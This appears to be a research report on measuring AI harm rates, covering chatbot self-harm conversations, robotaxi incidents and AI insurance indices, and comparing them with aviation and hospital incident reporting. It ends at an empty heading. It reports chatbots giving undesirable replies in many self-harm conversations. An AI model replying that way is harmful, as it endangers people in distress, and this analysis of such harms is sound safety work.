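The rule is to give no estimate when experts cannot agree or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Confidence in the final result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates behind it. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate of the harm.

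The two trends then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or unknown, the question cannot be classified. The labels describe only direction, so a "receding" harm can still be very large, and a "mitigating" one can still be growing in total.

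In the last step, the analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in both periods). An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% interval from 2 million to 8 million. The method treats each quantity as log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), which makes half and double the estimate equally plausible. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and might be wrong by a multiple. A computer draws random values for all four quantities many times, works out the category each time and counts how often each category comes up. If a database sets a minimum for the harm, the computer excludes lower values.

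The method has no formula for choosing the factors. The resulting percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on the analyst's judgement of how wrong the estimates could be.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search AIID for incidents that fitted their question. The search returned 2 entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The model estimated from the incident descriptions that the 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

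Of those 12 entries, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three described a problem in general. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two of the general entries. One drew on OpenAI's statement of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Entries grew sixfold and harms at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a usable trend. Under their own procedure, the researchers abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, as 2024 does.

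Their actual estimate comes from company figures. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same rate would mean about 1.3 million people a week. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot.

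To estimate the US total, the researchers multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by 18%, the share who live in the US, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. The result was 34 million weekly US chatbot users for January 2024 (140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75) and 243 million for December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of users of every chatbot had one such conversation each week, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

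OpenAI had also published test results on how often its models responded well to difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers used these results to estimate that 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after two releases of GPT-5. Applying these shares to every chatbot gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

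Harm per conversation therefore fell by nearly half. The researchers classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, they assign a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

These weights are more cautious than a simple tally of the random draws. With the same inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and is roughly flat in the rest. The method limits the total weight of the four categories to the gap between the falling and rising shares, here about 69%, and assigns the remainder to "unclassifiable". Without this limit, an even split between rising and falling could look like strong support for both.

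The weakest assumption is that the share of undesirable replies in OpenAI's tests matches the share in real conversations on every chatbot. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by those shares, so the number of users cancels out of the rate. The rate fell from 60% to about 33% only because OpenAI's test results improved.

The trend probably does not come only from extending the results to other companies. If the other chatbots, with about 35% of users, had also started at 60% and not improved at all, the overall share would still have fallen to about 43%. The greater weakness is that OpenAI measured its own product, on conversations it chose because they were challenging. If the new models improved mainly on the kinds of conversation in the test, the true rate fell by less. The estimate for early 2024 is also an extrapolation, since OpenAI published no figures for models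 before GPT-4o.

The annual totals also hide a reversal. The researchers' own inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and, assuming a straight line between their user figures, about 150,000 a week in July 2025. After the new models arrived, the number fell to about 29,000 by December. The 1.7-fold rise in total harm doesn't show that the weekly number ended the period roughly where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

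A conversation is also a crude unit for this harm. Many of the suicides that reached the press followed thousands of messages, often between a teenager and a chatbot that played a character. The method gives such a long relationship little more weight than a few brief exchanges. The overall rate could fall even as the rate rose among the teenagers most at risk. The researchers suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately.

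### Where the method works and where it abstains

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same steps to four other harms, and the result was clearest for automated vehicles. NHTSA's data contained 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

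That weight is probably too high, because the comparison doesn't account for NHTSA's change to its reporting rules in mid-2025. The rate probably still fell. If it had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 incidents in 2025, so the new rules would have had to remove about 740 from the count in half a year, more than the total for 2024. The size of the fall is much less certain. Companies also report minor bumps that people never tell the police about, so a rate of 5.4 does not mean that automated vehicles crash more than human drivers, who have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

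The other three questions could not be classified. For wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, the researchers found only a handful of documented cases a year, and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. But only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud may report it to an official body, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, breaches fell from 117 to 50 in one widely used dataset, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

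Deliberate misuse is especially difficult to express as a rate because the relevant exposure is the number of attempts. A robotaxi company can count its miles, but scammers and hackers do not publish their attempts, and most of their failures go unrecorded. The number of Americans online has been stable since 2023, so using it as the denominator would make every increase in scams look like an increase in harm per exposure. The right choice here is to give no rate, which also shows that data on attempts are missing.

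### A single index for AI

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) construct an incident-to-usage ratio for frontier AI as a whole, as part of a plan for insuring AI agents. They divide an index of incidents by an index of usage, then recalculate the ratio without one or two of the underlying data series to see whether the result depends on any of them. This is a sensible check, but it cannot detect a bias that all the incident series share, such as growing press attention.

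The choice of usage measure matters as much here as in the hospital. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. AIID's count for the year grew by 55%, so incidents per dollar fell by over 60%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot use in the US roughly tripled, so incidents relative to chatbot use fell by about half. Neither figure measures the safety of AI, because the incidents include robotaxi crashes and false arrests that have nothing to do with business spending or chatbots.

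A unit of use also changes over time. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. A task at the end of a year may involve many more steps than one at the beginning, and more chances to do damage. If the number of incidents per task stayed the same, agents could have become safer at each step. The number of incidents per dollar would also depend on prices. For insurers, past losses therefore quickly become a poor guide to future ones.

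### Why a rate does not show a cause

Even a perfectly measured rate shows only how often harm follows the use of AI, not whether AI caused it. Santoro makes this point about medicine, where establishing cause requires a comparison with care that did not involve AI.

The patients in that comparison also have to be similar. Suppose that 10% of severely ill patients and 1% of mildly ill ones come to harm, whether or not a doctor uses AI. If doctors turn to AI mainly in difficult cases, the figures might look like this:

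| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With AI** | 800 | 200 | 82 | 8.2% |
| **Without AI** | 200 | 800 | 28 | 2.8% |

The AI appears to triple the risk even though it has no effect. Comparing severely ill patients only with each other would show this, as would randomly choosing which patients' doctors use the AI.

The estimates for chatbots have no comparison group. They measure how often a chatbot replied badly to someone in distress, but not how many people hurt themselves who otherwise would not have. That number depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, such as talking to a friend, calling a crisis line or telling nobody.

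Robotaxis can be compared with human drivers, but that group includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo explains that it cannot calculate a local rate for sober drivers alone because nobody records how many miles they drive. A robotaxi probably prevents more harm than the average suggests when it replaces a drunk driver, and less when it replaces a sober, experienced taxi driver.

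## How aviation reports and investigates

An accident rate does not explain why a crew misread a chart, or reveal how many other crews misread it and got away with it. Aviation therefore collects information through several channels, which in the US look like this:

| Channel | Who tells whom | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification | Operators tell the accident investigator | Start an investigation and save the evidence |
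| Independent investigation | Investigators tell the public and the regulator | Establish causes and recommend changes |
| Voluntary confidential reporting | Individuals tell NASA | Find hazards and mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden |
| Airline programmes | Employees tell their own airline | Fix problems within one company |
| Flight-data monitoring | Recorders on the aircraft supply the airline | Measure how often something happens |

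### Notification and investigation

US operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of every accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, these incidents now include some near misses in which the crew receives an automated cockpit warning to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

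Airlines and investigators need to preserve evidence quickly, before it is lost. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the recorder kept running after the landing and overwrote the audio of the event. *SAFO 26002* (2026), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends that company manuals tell staff to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after a reportable event.

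ICAO maintains the international rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, can send representatives. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. Their only objective is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability.

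The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot order changes. The FAA decides whether to turn the recommendations into rules. Because the board did not write the existing rules, it has less reason to defend them. In 2025 the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations, 14 of them urgent, including some about the airspace over Washington where a helicopter and an airliner had collided.

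US law also bars both sides in a civil suit for damages from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence, including its analysis and its finding of probable cause. They can use the investigators' separate factual reports, which contain such things as measurements and maintenance records, and hire their own experts to interpret them. NTSB staff may testify about facts but not give opinions. Victims can therefore still sue, but an airline can help investigators understand a crash without the board's conclusions being used as evidence against it in those suits.

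Annex 13 similarly restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside accident investigations, but a national authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.

Even in a well-run investigation, investigators learn little about human error from most accidents. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, gives three reasons: accidents are rare, the pilots are often dead, and survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous legal consequences. Reynard directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs to collect accounts from people who made a mistake and landed safely.

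### Why NASA collects the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early to 1,800 feet and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

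The lack of a reporting channel may not have been the only problem. *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, reports that United had also told the FAA about its crews' confusion. According to Linda Connell, who later directed ASRS, the FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information.

In May 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme and promised not to penalise most people who used it. After six months it had received no reports. Pilots would have had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports and suggested NASA, which employed researchers on human error and had no power to punish anyone. The NASA system opened on 15 April 1976 and was soon receiving about 400 reports a month.

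This is good evidence that a promise of leniency does little to encourage reporting when it comes from the agency with the power to punish. The change in who received the reports probably mattered most, but nobody tested its effect separately. Connell recalls that the FAA's deputy administrator also fought for stronger immunity, and industry representatives helped design the new system and then promoted it to their members.

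### What happens to a report

A pilot might turn the wrong way into a holding pattern, the oval that aircraft fly while they wait, because the chart shows the wrong direction. Even if the controller notices and no other aircraft is nearby, the pilot may have broken a rule, and the FAA could fine or suspend the pilot.

Anyone can file a report with ASRS, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The form has space for a narrative of what happened and an identification strip for the reporter's name and contact details. To qualify for relief from penalties, a pilot must be able to prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot learned of it or should have learned of it.

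The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. If the pilot meets them all, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

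That waiver protects the pilot if the FAA hears about the event from somebody else, such as the controller. A separate rule, with no ten-day limit, prohibits the agency from using the report itself in an enforcement case. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it was too generous. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme.

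Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with names attached. NASA tells people not to submit such reports to ASRS.

Two analysts initially screen the holding-pattern report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most of the staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which ones to analyse in full. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask, for instance, which edition of the chart was in the cockpit.

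NASA then returns the time-stamped strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that might identify those involved, often replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ", and staff destroy the original report. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. These protections also prevent later researchers from going back to the pilot with new questions.

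If the report describes a hazard, ASRS sends an alert to whoever can fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern at a navigation beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, and expected to correct the charts by 5 October. In another case, described by AOPA, pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert. The alert reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

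ASRS cannot order such changes. It also does not establish whether a report is true because, as Reynard explains, its rules do not let analysts check an account with other people. Its alerts are requests for others to investigate, which is appropriate when an investigation takes few resources and a missed hazard could kill everyone on a plane.

### What the number of reports can show

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

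These figures depend heavily on how reports reach NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting programmes. If another large airline connected its system, the total would jump even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Air traffic controllers contributed about 1% of ASRS reports until they got their own reporting programme, which passed copies to NASA. Their share then rose to about 10% (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012). A reader who saw only these figures might have mistaken the rise for a decline in the safety of US air traffic control.

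NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting, states that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample" of the events they describe. The FAA also advises that, in general, they should not be used to determine distributions or trends. Some people have never heard of the reporting system, some report only what frightened them, and some file mainly to protect themselves. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so self-protection is not the only motive.

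People in the industry have interpreted both rising and falling numbers of reports as good news. In 2023 NASA called a surge in reports a sign of "a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) says reports from the foundation's members fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and suggests better safety as one explanation, along with the season and lower participation. Both interpretations could be right, but if either a rise or a fall can mean greater safety, the number of reports does not measure safety.

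Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times investigation that found near misses in the NASA database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper said it was unclear whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more.

NASA once tried to avoid relying on voluntary reports by surveying pilots by telephone. Interviewers asked a sample of pilots how many hours they had flown and how many safety events they had experienced, which in principle gives both the numerator and the denominator of a rate. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a National Research Council review found the results should not be used to measure rates or trends. The review itself criticises the project for failing to run simple checks for suspect values, and notes that many respondents had apparently rounded their answers to numbers ending in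 0 or 5. Surveying a sample solves the problem of who volunteers, but the answers still depend on how accurately pilots remember.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that nobody had shown that any measure of incidents predicted fatal accidents. Even changes in the rate of non-fatal accidents had no demonstrated link to changes in the rate of fatal ones. So even a perfectly measured rate of near misses might have predicted deaths poorly.

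### Airline programmes and flight recorders

Since 1996, pilots at many US airlines have been able to report mistakes to their employer through an Aviation Safety Action Program, under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA. As with ASRS, pilots who report receive limited protection from penalties. The airline can respond to problems too local for a national system, such as a confusing page in its own checklist.

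NASA also sees weaknesses in programmes that stay within one company. Employees may hold back details of their own or colleagues' errors, and managers may suppress information that would embarrass the company or help a competitor. If an airline shares nothing, other airlines have to discover the same hazard themselves, as TWA did in 1974. Most of these programmes now support sharing their data with ASRS.

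In flight-data monitoring, airlines copy data from the recorders on their aircraft and use software to search for events such as an unusually fast descent shortly before landing. The search does not depend on anyone reporting these events. Because the data can cover every flight on a properly equipped aircraft, the airline can also calculate a rate. If 60 of 20,000 approaches to one airport include such a descent, compared with 20 of 20,000 at another, the rates are 3 and 1 per 1,000, and the difference is not due to pilots at the first airport being more willing to report.

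The flight recorder does not show why the pilots acted as they did. They may have descended fast because a controller cleared them late, because the approach chart was misleading or because they were in a hurry. A voluntary report can give the reason, and the recorder data can correct errors in the report. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

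Since 2007 the FAA, airlines and unions have pooled such data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Flying magazine reports that the NTSB later gained access to check whether an accident was isolated or part of a wider problem. A comparable step for AI would be to match a user's complaint with the system's logs, then search them for every similar case.

### Just culture in European law

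The European Union makes more reporting compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed kinds of event within 72 hours, and their organisation then normally has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Staff can voluntarily report anything else they consider a hazard.

Staff required to report their own mistakes would be unlikely to do so candidly if they could be dismissed for it. The regulation therefore requires a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. For example, a mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because two similar bolts share a drawer should be able to report it safely, but that protection should not extend to a mechanic who signs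 for an inspection that never took place.

The protection applies to employers as well as governments. An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of a report unless they committed wilful misconduct or showed a severe and obvious disregard for risk. With the same exceptions, governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them.

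Protection for staff who report is limited because national criminal law still applies. A prosecutor who learns of an event from another source can open a case, and a trial may be needed to establish whether a mistake was grossly negligent. Staff who report are well protected in an ordinary disciplinary hearing, but their protection is less certain after a fatal crash, when investigators most need them to talk.

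### How much of the improvement comes from reporting

Flying has become far safer during the life of these systems. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 how many times a passenger could board a commercial flight, on average, for each passenger death worldwide:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
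| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. ICAO's accident rate covers a wider range of accidents, including many in which nobody died. It fell from about 4 per million departures in 2011 to 1.87 in 2023, then rose to 2.56 in 2024. With so few accidents, one bad year is weak evidence about the trend.

It is unclear how much ASRS contributed to this, because many other things improved over the same decades. Jet engines fail less often, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and satellite navigation shows crews where they are. Boeing's accident statistics also show that the fatal accident rate of airliners fell steeply in the 1960s, before ASRS existed.

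The aftermath of TWA 514 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Besides prompting the reporting system, the crash led the FAA to require large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when they get too close to the ground. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Such an alarm directly addresses the kind of accident that killed the people on Flight 514, whether or not another crew has reported a confusing chart.

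Some of the rival explanations depend partly on reporting. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 rule that bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and helped shape crew training and collision-avoidance systems. NASA is describing its own programme, but the mechanism is plausible. If pilots' reports improved training and that training prevented a crash, the reports also helped prevent it.

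Private flying shows that a reporting system cannot produce airline levels of safety by itself. Private pilots have had access to ASRS since it opened, and they filed many of the 1,418 general aviation reports it received in February 2026. Yet GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025), a newsletter from a joint government and industry safety group, puts the fatal accident rate in US general aviation at 0.60 per 100,000 flight hours. US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one passenger. The comparison is rough because small aircraft with one pilot and one engine are inherently riskier, so it does not show that reporting achieves little.

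The strongest case for a wider effect comes from a joint FAA and industry programme that studied accidents, ranked possible fixes by how many deaths each might prevent and persuaded airlines to adopt them. The National Research Council notes that the government's goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% by 2007. The FAA later reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Again there was no control group, and terrain alarms were among the fixes. The result supports using data to choose safety measures, but voluntary reports were only one source of that data.

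Nobody can say what share of the improvement is due to reporting. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable, and the best evidence that the system does some good is the fixes that followed particular alerts. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* objects that many reports only describe again hazards that operators already understand but find hard to avoid, and that the money might do more good elsewhere.

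Processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. The US transport department values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so ASRS would cover its processing costs by preventing about one death every four years. This leaves out the time people spend filing reports and the cost of fixing the problems they report, but ASRS is probably still a bargain even if it accounts for only a tiny part of the fall in accidents.

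### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut power to the motor moving the tail and landed safely. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms, including the continuous stall warning. Engineers worked on the aircraft overnight and released it for the flight that crashed. As with United and TWA, one crew had survived the failure that killed the next, but this time there were only hours, rather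 than weeks, to pass on the warning.

Unlike the FAA in 1974, the regulator now had a procedure for such information. On 7 November it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, though the order did not mention MCAS by name. In December its engineers completed a risk assessment, which in simplified form works like this:

expected crashes = aircraft × flying time per aircraft × failure rate × share of failures that end in a crash

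According to the US House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. For this estimate, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March.

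Most of the 15 forecast crashes lay decades ahead, in a fleet that Boeing had yet to build, so the forecast was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft immediately than the total suggests. As an illustration, a fleet averaging 4,000 aircraft over 40 years would accumulate 160,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes would mean one for every 10,700. About 350 aircraft flying for the six months that a fix might take would add up to 175 aircraft-years, for an expected 0.016 crashes, or about a 1 in 60 chance of a crash during the wait. Someone could decide to wait based on that number, although it would still be a very high risk to accept from a single known defect.

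The calculation depended heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If half failed, every result would be 50 times higher, and the expected number of crashes during those six months would be about 0.8. The FAA had reasons to doubt that so few would fail. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure by then, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot. Neither had received the new instructions, so their record was not a fair test of pilots who had. But Boeing also had evidence from a simulator. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the outcome as "catastrophic".

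The Ethiopian crew knew the procedure and cut power to the motor, as it required. They were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The failure came from the assumption about pilots and the decision to treat the forecast as a guide to how long a repair could take, not from a lack of reports or of a denominator. Indonesia published its preliminary report within the 30 days that Annex 13 allows, and that report already described the repeated automatic commands. A more cautious rule would have grounded the aircraft until simulator tests with ordinary crews had shown that the 99% figure was realistic.

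There was also an earlier failure. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the transport department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification staff did not fully understand the change. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer to describe hazards may have no reason to look in incident data for one that the manufacturer has not fully described.

Voluntary reports would not have filled the gap. US pilots complained to ASRS about the MAX in late 2018, and one captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". But the reports that drew the most attention after the second crash described unexpected dives with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate. Although the complaints were good reason to question the aircraft and its manual, they did not identify the fault that brought down the Lion Air flight.

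Regulators moved faster in a more recent case. Nobody died when an Airbus A320 unexpectedly pitched down on 30 October 2025, but Airbus identified the design of its flight-control software as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus alerted operators and the European and US regulators issued emergency orders (NTSB, 2025). The decision was also easier, because Airbus could restore an earlier version of the software on most of the affected aircraft within hours, whereas the 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months.

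## Incident reporting in medicine and nuclear power

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, but with weaker results. In 1999 *To Err Is Human*, an influential report from the US Institute of Medicine, encouraged them to collect staff accounts of mistakes and injuries. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) surveyed hospitals for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), and all 189 that answered had a system for collecting these accounts.

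Hospitals also keep a written record of each patient's care. Researchers can read a sample of these records, count the cases of harm and check how many of them staff had reported. This gives medicine a direct measurement of the recording probability, which the AI incident databases lack.

### How much harm staff report

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) studied 795 adults admitted to three large US teaching hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had won outside recognition for their work on safety. Reviewers searched each patient's record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they looked for an injury that medical care had caused or contributed to, and a physician made the final decision.

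The record review found 354 harmful events. Software that screened the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four. The researchers give a combined total of 393, the sum of the three figures, so they may have counted some events twice. Either way, staff had reported only about 1%. At one hospital, the team also read everything else available about the patients and found that the trigger method had identified 95% of those who came to harm, while voluntary reports had identified none.

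The inspector general studied a national sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Physicians found 302 harmful events in the patients' records, and hospitals supplied information on 293 of them. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured 40 of those 293, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

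Hospital administrators thought staff had probably not seen most of the missing events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Infections are harder to recognize than falls because they develop over days and may look like part of the illness. Some of the omissions are defensible, since about half of the events in 2008 were not preventable. But the administrators wanted staff to report all harm, and none of those interviewed had a list of the events to include.

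The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*:

| Study | Patients from | Events checked | Captured by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | October 2004 | 393 | 4 (1%) |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | October 2008 | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | October 2018 | 266 | 94 (35%) |

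Hospitals missed 49% of the events in the latest study, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* describes the fall in the share missed, from 86% to 49%, as an improvement. But the 2012 study looked only at incident reporting systems, while the later one also included other kinds of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often found the 94 events they captured by reviewing records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). The figures therefore don't show that staff became more willing to report.

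The physicians found about 39 harmful events per 100 patients in both samples. A published running total of the events hospitals captured would have been misleading, because it would have grown about 2.5-fold over the decade for the same number of patients even though the amount of harm had not changed.

Legal requirements did not ensure reporting either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The sample is small, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

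Record review is an imperfect standard too. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* cites harm rates between 7% and 40%, and reviewers sometimes disagree about whether care caused an injury. A stricter definition of harm would probably raise the share of events that staff report, but it is unlikely to make that share a majority. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review that concluded that voluntary reporting captures about 4% of the events that trigger-based review finds.

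### Too many reports and too few investigations

Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health services already "collect too much and do too little", so getting staff to report more may not help. In aviation, reports are short and often inaccurate, and they serve to prompt an investigation. Airlines had investigated serious events systematically for decades before they added reporting systems, whereas hospitals adopted the forms and databases without that habit of investigation.

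Macrae identifies several problems with incident reporting in hospitals. Hospitals ask staff to report anything that could have caused harm, so common events crowd out surprising ones. Falls accounted for about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system, although hospitals could count falls in other ways. Managers treat a growing number of reports as a sign of a healthy culture, but a hundred reports of the same fault also show that nobody has fixed it. Staff often submit reports to their own line manager, who may filter out bad news or use the reports to discipline them. At airlines, a separate safety team that answers to the board usually handles reports.

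He also defends a kind of bias that statisticians dislike. If an airline warns its crews about a confusing chart, more of them notice the problem and report it. The extra reports make any trend unreliable, but they help investigators understand the chart.

Researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from English and Welsh primary care replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that more reports should not be the goal, but saw promise in targeting reporting at particular specialties or professions. They differ little from Macrae, who also wants narrower reporting criteria that change as new risks emerge.

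A reporting system can receive too many reports of falls and too few of fatal bleeding, so the record-review studies' finding that hospitals receive too few reports can be consistent with the criticism that they receive too many. The inspector general's sample from 2008 also supports Macrae's point about investigation. Of the 293 events in the sample, staff reported 40, and hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after five. Reporting all 293 would hardly have made patients safer if hospitals had still investigated only 28.

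Hospitals cannot investigate every case of patient harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* estimates that 27% of the about one million Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 were harmed, or some 270,000 people in one month. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in all of 2025. Hospitals therefore have to choose which events to study closely, and for the rest, a random sample of patient records is a better measure than a collection of incident reports.

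### England replaces its national system

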